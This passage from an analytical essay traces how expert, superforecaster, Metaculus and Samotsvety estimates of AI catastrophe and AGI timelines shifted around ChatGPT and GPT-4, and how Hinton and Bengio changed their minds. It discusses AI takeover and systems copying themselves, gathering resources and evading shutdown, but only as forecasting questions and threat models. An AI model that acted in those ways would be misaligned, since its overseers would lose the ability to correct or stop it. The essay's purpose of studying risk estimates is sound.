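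Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one gave no reason, and one had shifted some probability from extinction to AI takeover. That last person may have been just as worried as before, because the question didn't count AI takeover.

There were only three people, but their reasons were recorded at the time, which is rare. They became less pessimistic in response to the public alarm of spring 2023, as Ord's remark about warning signs would lead one to expect. GPT-4 itself may still have worried some people. The first forecasts date from April, so anyone it had frightened in March would already have included that in the starting figure.

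The skeptics' results are evidence against the idea that people only need to hear the case for worry. They spent the equivalent of two working weeks on it, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 points. However, the institute had recruited them for their low estimates, and they had already taken part in a four-month tournament. People who meet the arguments for the first time may react differently. Opponents also often fail to persuade each other on subjects other than AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of the scholars who had tried the method on other disputes reported changing their beliefs, and another 41% gave answers too complicated to classify as yes or no.

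The difference between the two studies' estimates does not show that GPT-4 drove the camps apart. Superforecasters gave 0.38% and experts 3% in 2022, while the skeptics gave about 0.12% and the concerned group 20% in 2023. But the institute chose the 22 people in the second study for their disagreement and asked them about a slightly broader outcome. The concerned group was a new set of people, so there is no earlier estimate to compare with its 20%. A rough comparison is possible for the skeptics, who had all been below 1% in 2022. At least one answered 3% in April 2023, though the broader question could explain that. The institute now runs a panel that follows the same experts over time, described in *Introducing LEAP*, but it began only in 2025.

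### How the study scored a crux

Participants used "crux" to mean a question whose answer would change someone's forecast. They wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030, so that people could learn something well before 2100. Participants and staff suggested about 250 ideas. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and gave four questions about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each person's implied estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

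They scored each question by its value of information, meaning how much less uncertain a person expects to be after learning the answer. Uncertainty about an event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p)

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest at 50%. The score is then

value of information = H(now) − [chance of yes × H(if yes) + chance of no × H(if no)]

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 20%. Alice sees a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Alice's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if it can and fall to 15.7% if it can't. Learning the answer would reduce Alice's uncertainty from 0.2173 to 0.2128 on average, so the question's value is 0.0045. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove the full 0.2173, so the question is about 2% as valuable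 as that.

A score of 2% was near the top for the concerned group. Even when Rosenberg and colleagues picked the best question for each individual, the median score was 5.3% of an oracle's among the concerned and 9.5% among the skeptics. No event on the list that could happen by 2030 would settle the matter for a typical participant.

A second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. For example, Blake, a skeptic, puts the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant, puts it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. The question in this example is whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation.

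| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds this | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe estimate if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe estimate if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A compromise between their two forecasts gives a 22% chance that METR reports such a finding. The gap after 2030 should therefore average about 21.7 points, one point less than today. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use, that removes about 5% of the disagreement, and no other question they found would bring the camps closer together. The gap narrows mainly because METR will more likely report no such finding, which would make Yael slightly less concerned, while Blake's view would hardly change either way.

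### What each side said would change its mind

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: estimate if it does | Skeptics: chance it happens | Skeptics: estimate if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | | 25% | | 0.1% |
| METR finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
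| Major powers at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| A theoretical solution to alignment that careful thinkers accept | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| An enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 3% | 0.09% |

(All figures are group medians.)

The skeptics wanted to see those abilities demonstrated, and if METR found them, the skeptics' median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. They also cared about whether anyone would have the means to kill everybody, since many of them thought extinction unlikely because killing eight billion people is hard. The concerned group cared most about progress on alignment. A good theoretical solution would lower their median from 25% to 2%, but it would not change the skeptics' median.

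Each camp's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, would halve their estimates. Most skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said such a change would make no difference to them. One explained that these researchers already seemed to think very differently, so there was little reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

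Some popular topics had no effect on the typical person's estimate. The median person in each group said theirs wouldn't change if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, if the government required developers to test AI systems before deploying them, or if there were four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence on sub-goals such as self-preservation.

The skeptics' numbers are small partly because, to be consistent, a confident skeptic has to expect to remain one, even if later evidence changes their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% today can't also see a more than 10% chance that they will one day put it above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%.

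These answers are all people's predictions of their own reactions, and the study gives two reasons to doubt them. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about AI killing people in two events, their median estimate if it happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on a version of the question, the median was 17%, so the same kind of news went from raising their estimate to lowering it. The concerned participants also mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of how policymakers and the public were reacting.

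### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about what follows

Both the skeptics and the concerned group thought powerful AI would probably exist by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. Powerful AI was defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The groups disagreed about when AI will displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median skeptic said 2450.

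The skeptics had several reasons for expecting a four-century wait. The last few percent of tasks might need humans for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars. AI's physical abilities might lag far behind its mental ones. Societies adopt new technology slowly, and may choose not to deploy some of it. The median skeptic saw a 20% chance that humanity would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, five times the median among the concerned.

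The camps looked much closer on a longer view, a result that 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also picked out. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe drop in human well-being. Over the next thousand years, the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance of at least one of these, and the median skeptic 30%. The concerned expected nearly all of that danger before 2100. The skeptics gave 7.6% to the years before 2100, 12% to the following century and 20% to the eight centuries after that. (These are separate medians, so they don't add up to 30%.)

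Skeptics and concerned participants had an underlying disagreement about whether extinction or survival needs explaining. Skeptics typically listed the things that must all go wrong before everyone dies, multiplied their probabilities and got a tiny chance of extinction. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described listing what must all go right for humanity to survive, multiplying those probabilities and getting a small chance of survival. Both calculations are valid given their starting points, and benchmark results before 2030 can't settle which starting point to use.

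### How the 2022 forecasts have held up

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

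On AI, both groups expected too little, the superforecasters especially. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate) | 25% | 7.2% |
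| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In 2022 the median expert expected the Olympiad gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035, but it came in 2025. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, an earlier set of forecasts for MATH and MMLU had also proved far too low by the summer of 2022, while the tournament was under way.

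Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the experts missed by more. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The AI experts and climate experts are mostly different people, so the climate errors are only weak evidence about the AI forecasts. But specialists in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and in AI that happened to make their forecasts more accurate.

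### Should underrating AI progress count against a low estimate?

The rule for updating gives a rough estimate of how much the four AI results favor the experts. On the Olympiad question, the experts gave the actual outcome 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. The ratios for the other three questions are 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and someone who started with even odds on which group better understood AI progress would end at about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But the results aren't independent, since the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all of them. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the ratio is nearer 3, which still favors the experts as judges of how fast AI improves.

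Applying this to catastrophe is harder. The skeptics in the 2023 study already thought powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100. If catastrophe depends on such AI, making its arrival certain would raise their median estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. They also thought AI was 70% likely to reach the study's coding milestone by 2030, a slightly higher chance than the concerned group gave, but their median estimate was 0.12% whether or not it did. A skeptic with these views can be wrong about every benchmark and still keep an estimate near 0.1% without contradiction.

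The expectation of a four-century wait is much more vulnerable to evidence of fast AI progress. The skeptic with the alias James said that their view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because building general AI, having it go wrong and having it kill everyone would each take time. Anyone who reasons this way and has just underestimated AI progress by a decade should suspect that building general AI will take less time than they thought, and should move some of the risk they had placed after 2100 to before it. How much is unclear, since an Olympiad medal is no evidence about whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals or whether a few humans would survive an attack. The superforecasters' record is a reason to think 0.38% is too low, but it isn't enough to justify the experts' 3%, let alone 20%.

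The institute also checked directly whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. This result gives neither side much reassurance, because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or trends that continued. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. Someone who always expects next year to look like this one would have done well on such questions and would also put extinction near zero, but their score is a poor guide to how they would do in a period of abrupt change.

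Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged in an 80,000 Hours interview about superforecasters and experts that both groups might be wrong. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

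## Metaculus and the Samotsvety forecasters

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, kept taking forecasts after the 2022 tournament had closed. Anyone can join, make forecasts and revise them on any day, and the site scores users as questions resolve. When a question asks for a date, each user assigns probabilities to the possible dates. Metaculus combines these into a community forecast, giving more weight to recent answers, and displays the median. The median can change within hours, so its history is the closest thing to a continuous record of what forecasters thought as ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

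### When the AGI dates moved

Two of the site's questions are about when someone will publicly announce AGI, but their criteria differ greatly. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) covers "weak AGI", which requires a single system to pass a Turing test (convincing judges that it is human), work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do SAT math from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, "strong AGI" requires a single system to withstand two hours of questioning by people trying to expose it as a machine, show expertise in many fields and have the robotic skill to assemble a car from instructions.

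| Date of reading | Weak AGI | Strong AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| April 12, 2022 | 2036 | |
| April 19–21, 2022 | November 2032, then January 2032 | 2045 |
| June 19, 2022 | January 2029 | |
| July 2022 | March 2029 | June 2036 |
| September 2022 | | July 2043 |
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| *November 30, 2022: ChatGPT* | | |
| December 9, 2022 | October 2027 | |
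| *March 14, 2023: GPT-4* | | |
| March 24, 2023 | About 2025 | About 2033 |
| Spring or early summer 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |

People recorded these figures at the time. The best record for 2022 is *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a blog post whose writer doesn't worry about rogue AI but kept checking what the post jokingly calls the apocalypse. The October 31 figures are from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and the March 24 figures are from Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*.

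The forecast date for weak AGI moved nearly 17 years earlier in a little over a year, with about 14 years of that shift occurring before ChatGPT's release. Nine days after the release, the date was at most 14 months earlier than at the end of October. For strong AGI, about 17 years of the 26-year shift occurred before ChatGPT. Metaculus forecasters had made most of their adjustment in response to, or at least at the time of, systems that few members of the public had heard of.

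The forecast wait for weak AGI fell from about 20 years to six and a half between early 2022 and June. Between October 31 and the following spring, it fell from five or six years to less than three. The later drop was smaller in years because the wait was already much shorter, but it still roughly halved the wait.

The strong AGI date is also noisy. It moved seven years further into the future between July and September 2022, with no obvious cause. The drop of about eight years after October was only slightly larger, but it lasted. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in February 2025.

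### What caused the drop in spring 2022?

In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), Scott Alexander matched the steepest week of the drop in the weak AGI forecast to three announcements: DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from a description; PaLM, a large language model from Google; and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that showed how to get better performance from the same computing power. The size of the reaction puzzled Alexander, because there had been four or five equally exciting advances in the previous decade, yet these three had apparently halved the remaining wait.

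Alexander also worried that the forecast may have moved because of an information cascade, in which members of an insular group take their views from each other. Earlier that month, Yudkowsky had written on LessWrong that AI would probably kill everyone, and fairly soon. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong. The post contained little new information about dates, so if it moved the forecast, it did so by changing forecasters' mood.

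New participants may also have contributed to the drop. Leong (2022) reported the first part of it, from about 2042 to 2036, in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, and a commenter noted that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. Suppose all 70 newcomers gave dates before 2036 and nobody else changed their forecast. If everyone counted equally, the new median would be the original forecasters' 38th percentile. Forecasts on these questions differed by decades. On April 20, the middle half of the strong AGI forecast ran from 2032 to 2067, according to a commenter on *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*. The 38th percentile could easily have been six years earlier than the median, so newcomers alone could have caused much of the first drop.

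They probably don't explain all of it. One person who already had a forecast on the weak AGI question moved it from 2034 to 2026 after DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images and play video games. The question requires one system to handle both language tasks and game playing, and this forecaster had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to combine them. Gato removed that doubt, so the update was as much about the question's criteria as about when AGI would arrive.

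The turn may not have come in April. One commenter on Leong's 2023 post, looking at a plot of the strong AGI forecasts, put it in December 2021, before any of these announcements. Another replied that the data were too noisy to identify a month.

Both sets of criteria make the dates hard to use. A commenter on Leong's 2022 post called the weak AGI tasks "already almost solved" and said a system could do all of them without being able to automate all human work. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the strong AGI question too stringent because it includes general robotic abilities, and robotics lags behind. An AI system could transform most office work, or become dangerous, while the strong AGI question remains unresolved because no robot has assembled the car.

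### The catastrophe forecasts doubled

Metaculus also has a set of questions about disasters that kill at least 10% of humanity within five years. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* works in steps. It asks for the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100, the probability that AI is the cause if one happens, and the probability that an AI catastrophe goes on to kill at least 95% of people. Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote the questions, multiplied the answers together and published the results on two dates. Tamay (2021), in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post with later updates, gives these figures:

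| By 2100 | June 19, 2022 | September 24, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (at least 10% die) | 3.06% | 6.16% |
| AI near-extinction (at least 95% die) | 1.56% | 3.39% |
| Catastrophes from the other six sources, added up | 6.6% | 6.5% |

The estimate for AI catastrophe doubled, while the median in the researcher surveys did not change. Nearly all of the forecasters' change was in how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The implied chance that it would kill at least 95% of people if it happened only rose from 51% to 55%. Forecasters had not become more pessimistic in general, since the estimate for nuclear war rose, the one for engineered pathogens fell, and the total for everything except AI hardly changed.

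With two readings 15 months apart, there is no way to tell whether the rise came with ChatGPT, GPT-4, the open letters or something else. The figures are also not the community forecast that every visitor can see. They come from a separate "Metaculus prediction", which gives more weight to people with better track records. Users had to reach a certain level and pay in the site's own currency to view it on an open question, so the public had no running record of it. The AGI date questions can't fill this gap, because they drew different forecasters and say nothing about danger. (The Forecasting Research Institute started a near-real-time record of catastrophe forecasts in September 2026, but *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that the forecasters are AI models.)

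At one point the community forecasts implied a 12.16% chance that some disaster, from AI or anything else, would kill more than 95% of people by 2100, while the weighted forecasts implied 3.66%. The weighting therefore changed the result more than threefold, compared with a twofold change over the 15 months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### Nobody can collect on a correct forecast of extinction

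A comment on one of Metaculus's extinction questions, which a reader quoted under Tamay's post, advises forecasters to give the lowest probability the site allows. If humanity survives, they win points, and if it doesn't, no one will care. The commenter was half joking, but the logic is sound. Suppose someone believes the probability of extinction is p and reports r. Under a logarithmic score, a standard way to reward accuracy, the expected payoff is

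p × log r + (1 − p) × log(1 − r)

This expected score is highest when r equals p, so people do best by reporting the probability they believe. But the first term is the score if everyone dies, and nobody would be alive to receive it. The remaining term, (1 − p) × log(1 − r), is highest when r is zero, whatever the person believes.

Another reader, Pablo, replied that hardly anybody would lie for this reward. The points arrive in 2100, and Pablo put the chance that Metaculus still exists then at 6%, the chance that a given user is alive at 1% and the chance that such a user still cares about points at 15%, which multiply to about 1 in 10,000. This is a good reply to the charge of deliberate gaming, but it also means that accuracy earns almost no reward, so these forecasts depend on people's goodwill and willingness to make an effort. Pablo accepted that the incentive to answer low could have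 some effect on questions with nearer deadlines.

The latest available community forecasts also show how little care some of these questions get:

| Question | Community forecast | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|
| When will weak AGI be announced? | October 2027 | October 30, 2025 |
| When will strong AGI be announced? | September 2032 | March 15, 2026 |
| Will at least 10% of humanity die within five years, by 2100? | 35% | November 8, 2025 |
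| If a global catastrophe happens, will AI be the cause? | 25% | June 21, 2026 |
| If AI causes one, will at least 95% of people die? | 26% | October 2025 |
| Will humans be extinct five years after AGI? | 2% | October 2025 |
| Will humans be extinct before 2100, from any cause? | 1% | November 8, 2025 |

(The strong AGI date is from the Longterm Wiki, which keeps copies of forecasting pages.)

The bottom two rows are inconsistent. If strong AGI is likely in the 2030s and there is a 2% chance of extinction within five years of it, then the chance of extinction by 2100 can't be much below 2%, yet jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) stood at 1%. About 1,700 people had answered that question, compared with 140 for the one about AGI. The 26% is also uncertain. In December 2024, the same question, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), stood at 45%, with the middle half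 of the forecast between 13% and 86%.

Multiplying the third, fourth and fifth rows gives about a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 2% chance of near-extinction. These figures are not comparable with the 6.16% and 3.39% from 2023, which came from the weighted forecasts.

### Samotsvety's estimates before and after ChatGPT

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with strong track records, some of them superforecasters. In 2022, most of them read or skimmed a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and they discussed it section by section over several weeks. Eli Lifland, one of the group's founders, then collected forecasts from 11 members, which Samotsvety (2022) published on September 9:

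| Question | All 11 | Five members new to effective altruism | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |

(The middle column covers members who weren't highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. The takeover question assumes that no other catastrophe comes first.)

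Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answer to each question and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. If two people say 10% and 50%, for example, their odds are 1/9 and 1. The geometric mean of those odds is 1/3, which is a probability of 25%, compared with an ordinary average of 30%.

Forecasters with good records disagreed widely about the risk. The tournament's superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Samotsvety's 25% was for takeover, which is a broader outcome, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. Samotsvety recruited some members through social connections, which Lifland said had tilted the group toward effective altruism. The five members from outside that movement gave a takeover risk little more than half as high, even though they thought AGI by 2100 slightly more likely, so the two sets of members disagreed mainly about how dangerous AGI would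 be. Even these five members' estimate was far above the superforecasters'. Lifland didn't publish anyone's reasons, because the forecasters were short of time.

Samotsvety met again on January 21, 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release. The research group Epoch AI was preparing a literature review and had asked for new forecasts of when AGI would arrive. It later rated the result the best judgment-based forecast in the review. On average, eight forecasters gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023). The years by which they each put the chance at 50% ranged from 2034 to 2060, with a mean of 2041, and six of the eight were before 2040.

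Samotsvety described its September forecasts as "a bit lower" than these January ones. The difference looks larger, since in September the group gave AGI only a 32% chance by late 2042, but the definition had also changed. In September, AGI meant AI that transforms the economy about as much as cheap substitutes for all human labor would. In January, it meant a system that passes a demanding Turing test against a knowledgeable person with access to experts. A machine might well pass such a test years before it transforms the economy, so some of the apparent shift comes from the change in definition.

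The group gave three reasons for its revision. First, members had had more time to think, including about whether they had mostly encountered arguments from one side. Second, they relied less on simple statistical rules for estimating when something unprecedented will happen, and more on year-by-year projections of AI progress that considered a possible slowdown or a war over Taiwan. Third, they had spent a lot of time using the latest models, seen other people build impressive applications on them, and noticed that Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI. Only the third reason relates to events around ChatGPT, and the group didn't say how much each reason mattered.

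None of the three is about how hard AI is to control. Samotsvety also didn't repeat its risk questions in January, so nobody can tell whether or how the 25% and 38% would have changed.

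## Three scientists who changed their minds: Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter

Metaculus users left little explanation of their changing forecasts, and Samotsvety gave only a short list of reasons. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter changed their minds in public in 2023 and explained why at length. Hinton and Bengio helped develop deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT. In deep learning, large neural networks learn from examples by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between artificial neurons. Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist and wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a prize-winning 1979 book about minds and machines. All three had talked about the future of AI years earlier, so their accounts of what they used to think can be checked.

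### Hinton doubted early on that people could control AI

After giving a keynote talk at the Royal Society in London in 2015, Hinton told Nick Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Hinton said he was "in the camp that is hopeless" because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

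When the reporter asked whether an AI could be controlled at all, Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said that a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

For the interview book *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) asked Hinton when a machine might hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person. Hinton thought there was a reasonable probability of this happening in 10 to 100 years, but a very small probability of it happening before the end of the next decade. He also thought there was a big chance that something else would wipe out humanity within the century. He considered nuclear war and a virus made by a disgruntled graduate student much bigger existential threats than AI, and said people should worry about those, "not ultra-intelligent systems".

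Together, the two interviews suggest that Hinton never thought smarter-than-human AI would be safe, but thought it was so far away that people could ignore the threat for the time being. He didn't give a probability of catastrophe in either interview.

### A joke, GPT-4 and a new date

Hinton says PaLM, Google's language model from spring 2022, helped change his mind. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* quotes him as saying it "could actually explain why a joke was funny". Google's researchers had written the test jokes themselves (The Next Web, 2022), so the model couldn't simply repeat an explanation from the web.

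Google announced PaLM nearly eight months before ChatGPT came out. It was one of three announcements that Scott Alexander matched to the week when Metaculus's forecast date for AGI moved earlier most sharply. If PaLM's explanations of jokes influenced Hinton as much as he says, he changed his mind partly around the same time as the forecasters, though the public only heard about it a year later.

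His alarm didn't show at the time, though. In *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought*, a GV podcast from April 12, 2022, he says that deep learning hasn't "hit any roadblocks" and jokes that he always believes AI is about five years away. He doesn't mention any danger. He may have recorded the interview before he saw PaLM's results. The podcast was also an unlikely place for a warning, because GV, a venture capital firm, presented it jointly with Google AI.

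GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Hinton told Google that month that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He went public in a *New York Times* interview on May 1. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports that the new language models, especially GPT-4, had made him realize how smart machines can get. He forecast by comparing AI with what it had been five years earlier and projecting the same difference forward. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes him as saying he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and adding, "Obviously, I no longer think that." On May 3, he predicted on Twitter that they would arrive in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

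The recollection of 30 to 50 years matches the record fairly well. In 2015 the estimate for AI was at least 55 years, and 30 to 50 years falls in the middle of the 2018 range of 10 to 100 years.

The *Times* article left some readers thinking that Hinton had resigned to criticize Google. He corrected this the same day in a tweet, which TechSpot's *Artificial intelligence pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google over risks of emerging tech* reprints. He wrote that Google had acted very responsibly and that he had left so he could talk about the dangers without considering how that affected the company. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* gives his age, 75, as another part of the reason. So his silence about AI risk while he worked at Google is poor evidence that he wasn't worried. The 2018 interview is better evidence, although he was still at Google,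 because he went out of his way to rank AI below other threats.

### Why digital networks might learn better than brains

Shorter timelines were only part of Hinton's explanation. Fortune (2023) reported that he told MIT Technology Review he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. His main argument for his new view was about how knowledge passes from one mind to another. He presented it in a Cambridge lecture on May 25, summarized in the abstract in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), and again in Hinton (2023), *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, for a talk at MIT that fall.

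Manufacturers make digital chips so precisely that different chips can run exactly the same computation. This takes a lot of energy, but it lets engineers copy a network's weights from one machine to another. Hinton calls such computers immortal because if one machine breaks, the network can still run on others.

Hinton calls the brain a mortal computer. Its knowledge consists of connection strengths suited to its own particular cells, so they would be useless in another brain. That knowledge is lost when the brain dies, unless the person has taught it to somebody else. Teaching is indirect, with the student observing what the teacher says and does and slowly adjusting until they respond in a similar way.

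Suppose a thousand identical copies of a digital network each read a different set of documents. Each copy computes how its weights should change to better predict its own documents. The copies then average these changes and all apply the result, so they remain identical and each has learned from all thousand sets. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton said in the talk that Brown describes.

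Bengio took up the argument from the Cambridge lecture and added a figure: human speech carries about 39 bits per second. To see what that means, take a network with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits. One full set of changes is 16 trillion bits, and reading it out at the speed of speech would take

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 39 ≈ 410 billion seconds

or about 13,000 years. A data link that carries 400 billion bits per second needs 40 seconds. This comparison flatters the machines somewhat. A listener who already knows a lot can learn a great deal from one sentence, while most of those 16 trillion bits are tiny adjustments that matter very little.

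Finally, Hinton argues that language models have far fewer connections than a human brain, yet he estimates that they know about a thousand times as much as any person. He had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. In an interview reprinted by Today in the Markets, he says that their ability to share knowledge made him realize that they "may be a better form of intelligence".

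Hardly any of this was new in 2023. Companies had been training large networks by averaging across copies for years. Hinton told Ford in 2018 that "there's no way that you can give me your connection strengths", and that very advanced AI would need communities of systems that pool what they learn, though he expected those communities to work much as human ones do. By the April 2022 podcast he was distinguishing mortal from immortal computers. He thought immortality useful for things like banking, but he was more interested in the mortal kind, because people might one day grow cheap, low-power chips for a toaster that can discuss how you like your toast. A year later he told an audience that "we've got immortality, but it's not for us".

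So the conclusion changed although the premises did not, presumably because PaLM and GPT-4 showed how much a network can learn in this way.

This argument covers only how machines could come to know more than any person. To explain why they would do harm, Hinton relies on the much older idea of instrumental convergence. He expects AI systems to seek control once somebody lets them set their own subgoals. Knowing a lot is also different from reasoning well, and people learn to reason from far less text than a language model does. A thousand copies of a model are an advantage only if there are a thousand useful datasets for them to read.

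### Hinton's numbers

In 2023 Hinton mostly avoided probabilities. "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," he says in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*. But by October he had called AI a bigger threat to humans than climate change, according to *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023). A person could hold both this view and the one he gave Ford, though the change sounds like a reversal, and he had already compared AI with nuclear war and engineered viruses in 2018.

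In a question-and-answer session in June 2024, Hinton said he personally put the existential risk from AI above 50%, but that 10% to 20% was more plausible once he accounted for the views of people who think the risk is smaller. On BBC radio that December, he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%.

Hinton's answer therefore depends on whether he gives his own impression or defers to his colleagues. The gap between the two estimates is larger than almost any change over time that the surveys and forecasting sites recorded. In a January 2024 lecture that the writer Rivka Galchen attended, he told students, "And now I'm going to die before the end," but his tone doesn't make clear which estimate he has in mind.

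By late 2025 he had the beginnings of a solution. TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* reports his proposal that AI should care for people somewhat as a mother cares for a child. The idea goes back to the one exception he had allowed at the Royal Society ten years earlier. He seems to have forgotten that exception in May 2023, when he said he didn't know "any examples of more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent things", quoted by The Decoder (2023).

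### Bengio had read the arguments before they moved him

Ford also interviewed Bengio in 2018, and Bengio was more dismissive than Hinton. He said AGI wouldn't come in the next few years but refused to guess a date because "we have no clue". When Ford asked about warnings of a superintelligent AI that keeps improving itself, Bengio said, "I'm not concerned about these things." He called such scenarios "science fiction" and said they didn't fit the way people built AI, though things might be different in a few decades. He thought they distracted from killer robots, manipulative political advertising and biased data.

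About a year later, Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the danger of machines that pursue the wrong goals. In his essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published on August 12, 2023, he recalls that he understood Russell's arguments intellectually but hadn't absorbed what they meant for his own career. He still believed that AI research was broadly on a good path and that existential risk would matter only in the distant future.

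This makes Bengio a useful case for the attention explanation. More than three years before ChatGPT, he had come across a careful statement of the argument by one of the best-known people in his field, and it barely changed his view. So his change of mind in 2023 didn't come from hearing the argument for the first time.

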